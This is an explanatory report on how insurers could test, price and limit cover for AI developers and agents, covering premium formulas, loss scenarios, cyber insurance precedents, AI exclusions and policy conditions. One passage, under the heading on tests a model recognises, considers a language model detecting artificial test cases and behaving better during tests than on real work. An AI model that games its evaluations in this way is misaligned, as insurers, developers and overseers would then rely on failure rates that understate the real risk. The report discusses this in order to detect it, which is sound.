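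If each task is separate, the single-try score suits an insurer better than the lower, stricter one, because the number of mistakes depends on the average failure rate, which the single-try score measures. The stricter score matters more when one error spoils a long job. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only 85% of jobs with 16 steps.

Repeated tries also show whether errors are random. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries, so if its errors were random, it would have got all 16 tries right on about 70% of questions. It did so on 92.4%, because it got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right. Testers can find such consistent errors with one try, and the developer can then fix them or keep the agent away from those cases. Until then, nearly every customer with the same request will get the same wrong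 answer.

An insurer couldn't use any of these percentages as the failure rate of a real product. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong, so the exam is harder for models than ordinary work of the same kind. The pattern of errors is more useful. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which would matter to an insurer if the refund agent judged photographs of damaged goods. Employees' mistakes can lead to claims too, and individual people were right 91% of the time on the original question from each group.

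### Tests that a model recognises

A test can mislead an insurer if the model detects the test and behaves differently because of it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model might do something similar without being programmed to. If every invented customer has a name like Jane Doe and an order number like 12345, the model could detect that no real money is at stake and behave differently. If it fails once in 10,000 tests but once in 1,000 real tasks, running more tests would only make the insurer more confident in a failure rate that is a tenth of the real one.

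The best remedy is to use real cases. Before launch, testers can replay old customer emails. After launch, the company can have people check a random sample of the agent's decisions. If they find 30 errors in 3,000 live decisions when the test results implied three, the tests were unrealistic, whether or not the model recognised them. This works for common errors but helps much less with rare disasters, which probably won't appear in the sample, or with attacks that nobody would want to try on real customers.

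### When the model changes

A developer can make a test result obsolete without replacing the model. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on 80.5% of the question groups when it reasoned at length, but on only 63.1% at a low reasoning setting. A company that lowered this setting to save money would be running a less reliable product than the one the insurer tested. Downstream developers also depend on their providers, who may update a model without explaining what changed.

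Munich Re's white paper allows the insurer to pause the guarantee, change the threshold or change the price if the underlying model gets worse. A pause protects the insurer but leaves the developer without cover when it is most likely to need it. Trout and colleagues recommend regular retesting.

Tests still have an advantage over claims, since testers can repeat 3,000 tests on a new version within days, while a new set of claims would take years. But a rerun of that size can miss a serious change. If the failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the testers should expect six failures instead of three, but about one time in seven they will find three or fewer. Judging 3,000 answers also takes 100 hours at two minutes each, although software can do much of this when the right answer is clear.

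### When the evaluator also sells the insurance

Proeve objects in Insurance Thought Leadership that test data can't be independent if the evaluator is also the insurer, and names Armilla and AIUC as examples. Trout and colleagues see the insurer's involvement as an advantage because an insurer pays for its own mistakes. Weil prefers verifiers who answer to an insurer for the same reason.

That reply is strongest for a company like Munich Re, which evaluates models and bears the losses itself. It is weaker for AIUC and Armilla, which are coverholders, the Lloyd's of London version of managing general agents. Proeve notes that Beazley is the insurer behind AIUC's policies. Unless AIUC's income depends on how the claims turn out, it could gain from passing more customers while Beazley pays the claims from those it should have failed.

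Even an insurer that bears every loss has reason to make its scores accurate only for its own use. It might exaggerate a danger when negotiating the price, and other insurers would be unwise to rely on its scores without checking them. An outside laboratory could repeat a random tenth of the tests. If it got very different results, the insurer or its customers would know not to trust the rest.

### Has anyone compared scores with claims?

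Proeve wants evidence that test results predict how often losses occur and how much they cost, but has not seen this shown publicly. Such evidence could hardly exist yet for AI agents, because there are so few claims to compare with the test scores.

Insurers may use tests of AI models before there is evidence that the tests predict claims. According to a presentation to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2022), 31 of 33 cyber insurers used automated scans of companies' systems, 23 of them when choosing whom to insure, despite uncertainty about whether the scans could predict claims.

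A study of moderate size could show whether test scores predict AI developers' claims. Suppose insurers divide developers into two equal groups by test score, and the group with poor scores has twice as many claims on average. The study would need about 70 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 4% of downstream developers have a claim each year, insurers would have to follow about 1,800 of them for a year. An insurer with 500 policyholders would need three and a half years, and by then both the tests and the models would be out of date. Several insurers that pooled their results could finish in one year.

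No such study is possible with only six frontier developers. Munich Re may already have the data for a more modest study of narrow products. It has sold guarantees for eight years and could publish the error rates it predicted beside the actual error rates of its customers' models.

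## How does a case-by-case assessment become a premium?

After the interviews and tests, the underwriter has to turn varied evidence into one number. The underwriter usually starts with the expected loss, which is the average amount the insurer would pay in claims each year, then adds enough to cover expenses, profit and the occasional year of unusually high claims. The arithmetic is easy, but for an AI developer most of the inputs are judgements.

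### The basic formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic version:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and exposure is how much the developer's system does in a year. Their product is the expected loss. The next three factors adjust this figure, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. System specifications cover features such as safeguards, whose effect on losses is hard to measure. The sector matters because a mistake in financial services can attract regulators and cause large losses, while the same mistake in a shop's stock control may cost very little. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that one cause will produce claims on many policies.

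The formula has no separate term for commissions, salaries and other running costs, so the "profit margin" has to include them. If these costs and profit together take 40% of the premium, the insurer divides by 0.6.

Take the refund company, with invented figures. Its agent handles 10 million emails a year, the underwriter expects one claim per 50 million emails, and each claim costs the insurer $200,000. The expected loss is $40,000 a year. The underwriter adds 20% because nobody checks the daily refund totals, takes off 10% because the customers are retailers, and adds 25% for accumulation:

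$40,000 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.25 / 0.6 = $90,000

| Factor | Where it comes from | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Usage records, or revenue as a crude substitute | Measured |
| Severity | Costs of similar claims without AI; red teaming for the worst cases | Partly measured |
| Probability | Failure rates from tests, and the share of failures that lead to claims | The failure rate is measured, the share judged |
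| System specifications | Inspection of safeguards and permissions | The features can be checked, but their effect is judged |
| Sector | Claims in the same industry | Mostly judged |
| Accumulation loading | Scenarios for shared failures | Judged |
| Profit margin | The insurer's own costs and targets | Costs measured, profit chosen |

Exposure is the easiest part of the premium calculation to improve. Trout and colleagues want model providers to pass usage data to insurers, much as devices in commercial vehicles report distance and speed. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones. The hardest part to improve is the accumulation loading, which covers the risk of many policyholders claiming at once. Trout and colleagues think this risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly.

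Multiplying so many factors compounds their errors. If each of the six in the numerator is 50% too high, the premium is more than 11 times what it should be. Some errors will cancel out, but not if the same cautious person chose every number. With so many factors, an underwriter can also easily count a safeguard twice. If the tests measured the agent's failure rate with a filter switched on, the filter has already lowered the probability, so the developer shouldn't get a further discount for it.

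### Pricing a $100 million policy

For a frontier developer, the underwriter can list several loss scenarios and work out what the policy would pay in each. A single average severity is of little use because the developer's losses might be $60 million or $2 billion. Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover above a $25 million retention. All the losses and frequencies below are invented.

| Size of loss | Chance each year | Policy pays | Expected claims per year |
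|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 10% | $35 million | $3.5 million |
| $150 million | 4% | $100 million | $4 million |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | $100 million | $0.5 million |

Expected claims total $8 million a year. If the insurer wants claims to take up 60% of the premium (its target loss ratio), it charges $8 million / 0.6, or $13.3 million. The rate on line (the premium divided by the limit) is 13.3%. If the underwriter halves all three frequencies, the premium falls to $6.7 million and the rate on line to 6.7%, and nobody has enough data to show which set of frequencies is more accurate.

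The premium also depends on the target loss ratio. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. At 40%, the same policy costs $20 million.

A low target makes sense here because this policy has at least a one-in-200 chance of costing the insurer the full $100 million in a year. Suppose the insurer sets aside enough capital to pay that in full, investors want 10% a year on the capital, and expenses take 20% of the premium. The break-even premium is then about $20.5 million, made up of $8 million for claims, $4.1 million for expenses and $8.4 million for investors. An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies can use the same capital to support many of them, so it could charge less.

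Either price would be high compared with related insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives typical premiums of 0.3% to 3% of the limit for technology errors and omissions cover and 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber cover, although insurers have suggested 6% to 10% for frontier developers.

The premium hardly depends on the catastrophe. Without insurance, the three scenarios would cost the developer an average of $22 million a year, including $10 million from the $2 billion loss. That loss accounts for only $0.5 million of the insurer's $8 million average annual cost, because the policy stops paying at $100 million. The premium would be the same if the catastrophe cost $20 billion, but it would rise by $6.7 million if the chance of the $150 million loss were 8% instead of 4%. An underwriter pricing this policy should therefore spend most of the available time on medium-sized lawsuits.

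### Where the frequencies come from

One source is expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people who know the subject for numerical estimates. The question has to be precise, for example how likely the developer is to owe more than $100 million within 12 months because of one model's output. The experts first answer separately, so that they don't just follow the most senior person. They then compare reasons and can revise their answers.

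Suppose three experts put the chance of the $150 million loss at 1%, 3% and 8%. The average is 4%, the figure in the table. An insurer that used the median, 3%, would charge $1.7 million less. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct choice, because expected claims rise in proportion to the frequency. One high estimate can therefore have a large effect on the price, so the insurer should find out whether the expert who gave it knows something the others don't. Independent experts are hard to find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that nearly all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, whose members would like cheap insurance.

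The underwriter can also look at known losses of a similar kind. If 200 large technology companies had 80 losses above $100 million over ten years, the frequency was 80 losses in 2,000 company-years, or 4% a year. But an AI developer's products might injure people, so perhaps drug companies are a better comparison. If 40 drug companies had 30 such losses over ten years, the frequency was 7.5% a year. These counts are invented too. Choosing drug companies instead of technology companies nearly doubles the estimate, so the result still depends on the underwriter's judgment.

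A causal model breaks the loss into steps. Suppose the developer faces two serious attempts a year to steal customer data through its agents. One in four gets past the safeguards, and one in five of those goes unnoticed long enough to cost $60 million:

2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10% a year

This shows how the developer could lower the premium. If better monitoring halved the share of thefts that go unnoticed, the frequency would fall to 5% and the premium would fall by $2.9 million. But the steps may be connected. Attackers skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably also better at staying hidden, so the one-in-five estimate may be too low. The model also leaves out any route to a loss that nobody thought of.

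Causal models cost more to build than tables of past claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers mostly pay for them when a potential loss is very large, as with earthquakes and nuclear accidents, even though sparse data make the results speculative. Spending a few hundred thousand dollars on modelling would be reasonable for a $100 million policy, but it would exceed the refund company's entire $90,000 premium.

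### Updating the estimate

The insurer can revise a guess as the years pass. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a frequency, because the underwriter only has to choose a best estimate and say how many years of experience it is worth. Suppose the estimate for the $60 million loss is 10% a year and the underwriter gives it a weight of ten years. That is equivalent to having watched the developer for ten years and seen one loss. After some actual experience, the new estimate is

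(1 + new losses) / (10 + new years)

After two years without a loss, the estimated annual loss frequency is 1/12, or 8.3%, and the premium would fall from $13.3 million to $12.4 million with the other scenarios unchanged. After one loss in two years, the frequency is 2/12, or 16.7%, and the premium would rise to $17.2 million. These frequencies come from the credibility formula for combining observed losses with other information, with k set at ten years.

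A weight of ten years leaves more room for error than it may seem to. It means the underwriter believes there's a 90% chance that the true frequency is between about 0.5% and 30% a year.

The weight is a judgement too, and it can matter as much as the estimate. If the underwriter gives the same 10% estimate a weight of only two years, two clean years lower it to 5%, and one loss in two years raises it to 30%. A developer that expects a clean record should therefore prefer an underwriter who is unsure of the estimate, because clean years will lower it faster. Ideally the underwriter would record the weight before the first year of cover, since it is tempting to choose it afterwards to fit the premium the insurer wants.

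Updating hardly helps in estimating the chance of the catastrophe. If the underwriter's 0.5% estimate carries the same weight as a record of one loss in 200 years, two years without a loss lower it only to 0.495%. If the developer releases a very different model, the underwriter should also give less weight to what they learned about the old one.

### What insurers charge for uncertainty

In principle, uncertainty about the chance of a loss doesn't change the expected loss. If the chance of a $1 million loss is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is 10%, and the insurer should expect to pay $100,000, just as it would if it knew the chance was 10%.

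Uncertainty about the chance of a loss matters if the insurer sells many such policies. With 100 independent policies and a known chance of 10%, it should expect about ten losses, give or take three. If the chance is either 1% or 19% for all of them, and the insurer doesn't know which, it should expect either about one loss or about 19. A cautious insurer has good reason to charge extra for this uncertainty.

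Insurance professionals seem to charge extra even when this reason doesn't apply. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers about imaginary risks. In some versions everyone agreed on the probability, while in others it was "ambiguous", meaning that experts disagreed widely but their best estimate was the same as in the first versions. The size of the loss was either known or uncertain.

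The underwriters worked at 43 companies, out of 190 the researchers had approached. One case concerned an underground storage tank with a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1 million. When the loss was uncertain, it could be anything from zero to $2 million, with the same best estimate. The expected loss was always $10,000, and the instructions told underwriters to leave out expenses and profit. The 32 who priced the tank gave these average premiums:

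| | Known loss | Uncertain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Ambiguous probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

Ambiguity about the probability alone raised the premium by 54%, and uncertainty about both the probability and the size of the loss raised it by about 85%. The same 85% increase would raise the $13.3 million premium in the earlier example to about $24.6 million. Even when both were known, the underwriters wanted 75% more than the expected loss, perhaps because they were thinking of their companies' other policies despite the instructions.

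The survey of actuaries, which drew 463 valid replies from 1,165 mailed questionnaires, is more puzzling. In one case, an insurer covers 100,000 computer parts that cost $100 each to repair, and either all of them fail or none does. This is a single bet, so it shouldn't matter to the insurer whether the 1% probability of failure is known or only a best estimate. But the typical actuary wanted about $1.22 per part when the probability was known and $11.11 when it was ambiguous, which would be a fair price if the chance of failure were 11%. When the parts failed independently, ambiguity raised the price only from about $1.05 to $2. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

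The reinsurers gave similar answers. For a defective batch of products with a 0.5% chance of a claim, uncertainty about both the probability and the loss doubled the price. Only 9% of the reinsurers surveyed replied, so the researchers also interviewed some. Those interviewed said they would usually charge more if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but would tend to refuse cover at any price if they suspected that someone was withholding an important fact, or if they couldn't tell how good the information was.

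An insurer might charge an AI developer more if its engineers openly disagree about a danger, and might refuse cover altogether if the developer redacts the evidence.

Only a small share of the people asked responded, and they were answering hypothetical cases with no money at stake. A real underwriter who charged 85% more might lose the customer. Still, Kunreuther and colleagues found the same pattern in three groups.

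Kunreuther and colleagues also point out that several people may add a charge for the same uncertainty. One actuary in the survey multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 and called this a confidence factor. If an underwriter unaware of this adds another 25%, and a reinsurer does the same, the price nearly doubles. The researchers suggest that actuaries and underwriters write down their adjustments so the company can see the total. This would be especially useful for AI, because the engineers who supply the frequencies may have rounded them up too.

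### How cyber insurers set prices with little data

Cyber insurers faced a similar shortage of claims data. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) studied how these insurers priced policies, when very little practical information was public. The researchers collected more than 180 filings that insurers made with state regulators from 2007 to 2017, mainly in New York, Pennsylvania and California, including 96 rate schedules.

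Some insurers admitted how little they knew. One wrote that "limitations of available data have constrained the traditional actuarial methods". In a presentation of the study, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrase this as "We don't know." Another had developed its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors", which they paraphrase as "We're using someone else's guess." Others drew on different kinds of insurance. One estimated how cyber losses would grow by using ten years of claims against people who manage pension plans and other funds.

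The simplest policies were for small businesses and charged every customer the same premium. One insurer assumed a 0.20% chance each year of a computer attack that would cost $49,800. It divided the expected loss of $99.60 by 0.65 to allow for profit, which gave a premium of $153.

Other insurers started from the customer's size. One charged $5,000 for $1 million of cover if the customer had up to $100 million in assets, rising to $45,000 for customers with up to $100 billion. A $5 million limit cost 2.99 times as much as a $1 million limit, and a $10 million limit cost 4.79 times as much. Some insurers also adjusted for industry, for example by charging healthcare companies 20% more and farms 15% less.

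A more detailed method adjusted the premium according to the customer's answers about security. One Californian insurer asked whether the customer had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. If both answers were yes, the underwriter chose a multiplier between 0.80 and 0.90. If both were no, the underwriter chose one between 1.10 and 1.20. The final price was a base rate multiplied by up to a dozen such factors, so it resembled the formula for AI.

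These answers could raise the price by at most half, from a multiplier of 0.80 to one of 1.20, while differences in assets changed the price ninefold in the other insurer's table. A written security policy is also weak evidence of good security. An insurer of AI developers that copied this approach would base its price mostly on a developer's size and would learn little about whether the developer can stop a faulty agent.

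The factors for higher limits also depend on an assumption about how common large losses are. If doubling the limit from $5 million to $10 million raises the price by only 60%, the insurer must believe that losses above $5 million are fairly uncommon. At least one cyber insurer took these factors from its professional liability policies. If very large losses are more common for AI developers than for the architects or consultants such policies usually cover, the same factors would make high limits far too cheap, even if the price of the first million were right.

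In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson inferred expected losses from the prices in 26 insurers' filings. Averaging many insurers' guesses can make them more accurate if the insurers' mistakes are independent. But if some insurers copied their competitors, the 26 filings might contain only a handful of separate opinions. The same problem would arise if AI insurers all relied on one consultant's model.

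Competition can also push the price below what the formula supports. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how insurers often enter a new market with small or limited policies, then learn the right price from claims. They may deliberately undercharge to win customers and collect data sooner. Suppose a rival offers the $100 million policy for $9 million. Matching it would mean an expected loss ratio of 89%, which leaves $1 million for expenses, profit and the possibility that the frequencies were too low. An insurer that is sure of its scenarios should let the customer go, but one that isn't sure will easily find reasons to lower its loss estimates.

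### Pricing one task at a time

Cyber insurers normally set a price once a year, but Xu and colleagues propose pricing AI agents task by task, using their scores for the actions in an agent's log, or trace. Each score starts with how hard the action would be to undo, from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. The method multiplies this by a weighted total of four other scores for how much the action affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens, and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. The risk of the whole task depends partly on the average action and partly on the worst ones, so that 50 harmless steps don't average out one dangerous step. A simple curve then converts the result into a probability of failure.

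The premium formula adds a charge for bad outcomes:

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5% of cases + $50

In the worked example, a coding agent repairs some software and then changes a live database. Only two of its ten actions alter anything, and nearly all the risk comes from changing the database without a trial run. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of a $29,200 loss, so the expected loss is $6,453. It also takes into account the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, $18,327, and arrives at a premium of $12,324.

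The $18,327 average loss for the worst 5% of cases must be too low. If 22.1% of cases lead to an average loss of $29,200, the worst 5% must average at least that much. Correcting the figure raises the premium to at least $15,586. Either way, nobody would pay over $12,000 to insure a single task that, by the paper's assumptions, an engineer could review for $80. The example is more useful for showing that the method would have raised an alert before the agent changed the database.

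The paper's main simulation uses assumed failure rates and losses for four kinds of task. Multiplying them gives the expected loss per task:

| Task | Chance of failure | Average loss if it fails | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | about $75,000 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | about $2,900 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | about $1,300 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | about $290 |

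These prices can't be realistic, because they imply that a company whose agent did 10,000 coding tasks a year would lose $29 million. The failure rates come from published benchmarks, not from insurance claims. Xu and colleagues checked whether the sizes of the losses were plausible against 31 public cases, from Air Canada's chatbot to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a healthcare payments company. Most of these cases did not involve AI agents.

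The researchers say that their results are not final actuarial rates. They had an expert check the method's labels on 300 real traces, and the expert left 295 unchanged. But the expert saw the suggested labels first, which makes agreement more likely. The expert, who fully endorsed the reasons for expecting a loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed them in the rest, couldn't check the dollar amounts because there were no claims to compare them with.

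The simulations are better evidence about how different pricing rules compare. With the charge for bad outcomes at 0.3, as in the formula above, premiums covered claims and administration in only 24% of simulated periods. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased that share to 80%, but fewer customers would buy at that price. Knowing each task's risk more precisely didn't prevent shortfalls if the premium left too little for the worst losses.

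Xu and colleagues also compared pricing with prevention on 1,000 real traces from coding agents. More accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, since they only changed who paid for them. Intervening in the riskiest 19% of tasks cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The dollar values are still assumptions, but the conclusion is plausible whatever the right values are. If a review costs $80 and a deleted database costs thousands, the insurer should require the review before negotiating the premium.

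### Turning judgement into points

If every underwriter weighs safeguards differently, a developer's premium depends on who assesses it. A rating schedule reduces this problem by setting a credit or debit for each feature in advance. The Californian insurer's questions about security policies are a simple example.

US fire insurers use the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which descends from a 1915 grading system and scores each community from 0 to 105.5. Inspectors award points for emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply, according to published standards. Insurers charge less for property in places with better scores. An inspector still has to judge whether the training is adequate, but can't give training more weight in one town than in another. A town can also see what it would gain by buying another fire engine.

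Trout and colleagues want something similar for AI agents, with a score based on safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and governance. Suppose an insurer gives the frontier developer 10% off for monitoring all its internal agents and 5% off for rehearsing an emergency shutdown, but adds 10% for weak protection of its model weights. The net credit of 5% lowers the $13.3 million premium by about $670,000. The developer would also know that fixing the weakness could save it another $1.3 million a year.

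Discounts in other kinds of insurance can be larger. Trout and colleagues report that premiums for nuclear plants have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security. On a $13.3 million premium, those percentages come to $5.3 million and $3.3 million, enough to fund a good deal of safety work. But both are less than the $6.7 million the developer would save if the underwriter halved its estimated loss frequencies. A schedule keeps the adjustments consistent, but the starting price is no more reliable.

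The points also need evidence. Trout and colleagues argue that fire and building-code schedules work, and cite an estimate that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. The estimate is good evidence for building codes, but it doesn't show that a community's score predicts its losses. Fire insurers can check this against a long record of fires, while an AI insurer would have to start with experts' opinions about what each safeguard is worth. A wrong opinion in a schedule affects every customer.

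A published schedule also encourages developers to do the minimum that earns each credit. If a rehearsal earns a 5% credit, some will hold one that lasts only ten minutes. The insurer can reward results instead, for example by giving the credit only if staff shut down a test agent within five minutes in an unannounced drill.

Frontier developers will never file enough claims to test whether the points are right, but thousands of downstream developers could file enough for a useful test within a few years. For that test, the insurer has to record each customer's price before and after the credits, then check whether the developers that earned discounts cost it less.

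## How do policy terms limit what the underwriter cannot measure?

Halving the assumed loss frequencies for the $100 million policy also halved its premium, and nobody had the data to choose between the two prices. The insurer can reduce what it would lose from a wrong price by changing what it promises to pay.

### Limits, retentions and dates

Suppose an underwriter knows only that a serious failure at the refund company would cost between $6 million and $100 million. With a retention of $250,000 and a limit of $5 million, the insurer pays $5 million for a loss anywhere in that range. It still has to estimate how often such failures happen, but not how much each one would cost.

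A sub-limit is a lower cap on one kind of loss within a policy. Life Insurance International, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that under a $5 million cyber policy, the insurer QBE would pay at most about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language models to avoid paying for their own. Tom's Hardware says another QBE term covers fines under the EU's AI Act up to 2.5% of the policy limit, or $125,000 on the same policy. Beazley had drafted a sub-limit for AI-related regulatory breaches but had not yet put it into any policy.

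QBE says that it is adding protection and that conventional cyber losses caused by AI remain fully covered. Whether the change adds protection depends on the old wording. If the policy previously paid nothing for LLMjacking, the buyer gains $250,000 of cover. If it covered LLMjacking in full without naming it, the buyer loses up to $4.75 million of cover. Brokers worry that insurers will extend such caps to other AI losses. But a sub-limit still produces some claims, so the insurer learns how often the loss occurs.

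Underwriters cannot measure how careful a developer will be, so they use retentions to give it a reason to be careful. That incentive weakens once a loss exceeds the retention. The refund company pays nothing directly for further damage between $250,000 and $5.25 million, although its next premium may rise. To preserve some of the incentive, the insurer could also make the company pay 20% of everything above the retention. In the earlier example of a $576,000 error that went unnoticed for 72 days, this would raise the company's share from $250,000 to about $315,000.

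Claims-made wording limits how long the insurer must wait to find out what it owes. A claims-made policy pays only for claims that victims bring during the policy year, whereas an "occurrence" policy pays for harm that happened during that year, even if the victim sues five years later. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Testudo chose the claims-made form for its generative AI policy.

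The developer therefore has to keep renewing its policy. If its chatbot gives harmful medical advice in 2026 and the patient sues in 2028, the 2026 policy pays nothing. The 2028 policy pays only if it still covers AI and covers incidents from 2026. An exclusion added at renewal can remove cover for years of past work.

### From silent cover to exclusions

An insurer can exclude a loss that it can't price even with a cap. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the current wave of AI exclusions to the exclusion of cyber risk about 20 years ago. Insurers found that they were paying under ordinary policies for hacking losses they had never priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

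Most US general liability insurers build on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO 42001. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office published six optional forms that exclude generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower form removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury.

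The narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". This covers chatbots, image generators, translation software and the predictive text on a phone. It arguably covers a fraud detector too, if "decline" counts as a response. A chatbot that follows hand-written rules falls outside the definition because it is not trained on data. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion, but point out that it does not distinguish a system that only writes text from an agent that takes actions.

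The words that link the AI to the loss matter as much as the definition. CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that this may include losses to which AI was only one contributor. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim. Courts usually interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, so the builder might still win, but only after a lawsuit.

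These forms don't affect the refund company's main risk, because general liability policies don't normally pay for a customer's purely financial loss. They matter far more to a chatbot developer facing a wrongful-death suit or a search company accused of defamation.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intends it for policies that include directors and officers insurance and errors and omissions insurance. CSIS objects to the word "alleged" because a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved.

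*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to Lloyd's insurers, sets out an "absolute" exclusion with the same wording. The exclusion also removes cover for claims over a chatbot's promises, a company's statements about its AI plans, and its failure to detect AI content made by someone else, so a company that has never used AI could have no cover if a deepfake fools its staff. An AI developer with this exclusion in its directors and officers policy would have little cover left, because nearly everything its executives tell investors concerns AI.

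### What regulators approved

In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed such requests, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine and AIG. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

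Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, Rosanes reports. These are filings in individual states, not policies, so one insurance group can account for many of them.

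Nobody seems to know how many policies contain AI exclusions. For *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) asked Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, but he didn't know. Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that an underwriter who can't remove one frightening risk may refuse the whole policy. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects rapid adoption, but told Jergler that competition could lead some insurers to charge extra for AI instead of excluding it. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover and would benefit from wide adoption, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately.

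Lam's argument is reasonable for a bakery, which loses little if its policy excludes AI, but much weaker for an AI developer, whose other risks are hardly worth insuring. An insurer that excludes AI also collects no AI loss data, because it pays no AI claims. Trout and colleagues therefore call exclusions a market exit with no clear way back.

### Conditions that name a safeguard

An insurer can cover AI on condition that the developer keeps certain safeguards. According to an FF News report based on a company announcement, every Armilla policy includes independent certification of the AI system. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters require answers to structured questions about AI governance. The Geneva Association finds that insurers who add AI cover to existing policies typically attach sub-limits or conditions.

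Conditions are useful because the underwriter can't predict whether a safeguard will still be in place in six months. Suppose the refund company's policy requires a person to approve every refund above $100. If an engineer turns approvals off during the Christmas rush and a fraudster takes $1 million, the insurer has grounds to refuse the claim. In some states, the insurer would also have to show that the breach contributed to the loss, which would be easy here.

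A vague condition, such as "reasonable human oversight", leaves the insurer and the company to argue about its meaning after a loss. The $100 rule is better because both sides can check compliance in the payment log. But specific conditions can become outdated. Replacing human approval with a more reliable automatic check would make the company safer but break the policy, unless the insurer agreed to the change.

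### When the product changes during the year

Munich Re's performance guarantees already allow for changes to a model. Proposals for liability insurance go further, but most are not yet standard terms.

| Term | Status for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Pause or new price if the model gets worse | Munich Re's white paper provides for it in guarantees |
| Quarterly tests | AIUC-1 requires them for certification; Trout and colleagues propose them for insurance generally |
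| Reassessment after a major training run | Proposed by Weil |
| Usage data direct from the model provider | Proposed by Trout and colleagues |

Trout and colleagues propose that auditors check a developer in two rounds, with time in between to fix any problems. A developer that didn't fix them could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. Performance tests and red teaming would recur about every quarter, and a full audit every year.

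Quarterly tests still leave long gaps. If a faulty update makes the refund agent lose $8,000 a day and nobody notices until the next test, the loss could reach $720,000 in 90 days. It would help to have a notice clause requiring the company to report a new model, a higher payment ceiling or a new type of customer before the change takes effect. The clause would have to exempt routine bug fixes, or the underwriter would receive notices every day. The company also could not report changes that the model provider makes without telling it.

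Trout and colleagues want model providers to send insurers usage data, which could fill that gap. The data could include which model version a developer uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often its agent makes payments. Anonymised summaries could show that a customer-service agent had started to give financial advice. Cloud companies already share security data with cyber insurers in this way. However, a model provider has a conflict of interest, because its records may later be used to decide whether its own model caused a loss.

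The policy also needs to state carefully what happens after a bad test result. If the insurer can cancel at once, the developer has cover only while its product looks safe, but an insurer that must wait until renewal may have to cover a product it would never have accepted. A reasonable compromise is to give the developer 30 days to fix the problem while cover continues.

The evidence that monitoring reduces losses comes from cyber insurance and is suggestive at best. Trout and colleagues report that the quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, well below the market, and attribute this partly to loss control. But the lowest quarter would average below the market even if insurers differed only by luck. More persuasively, a survey of German businesses found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies but by 250% across the economy,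 although companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

### One loss or 500?

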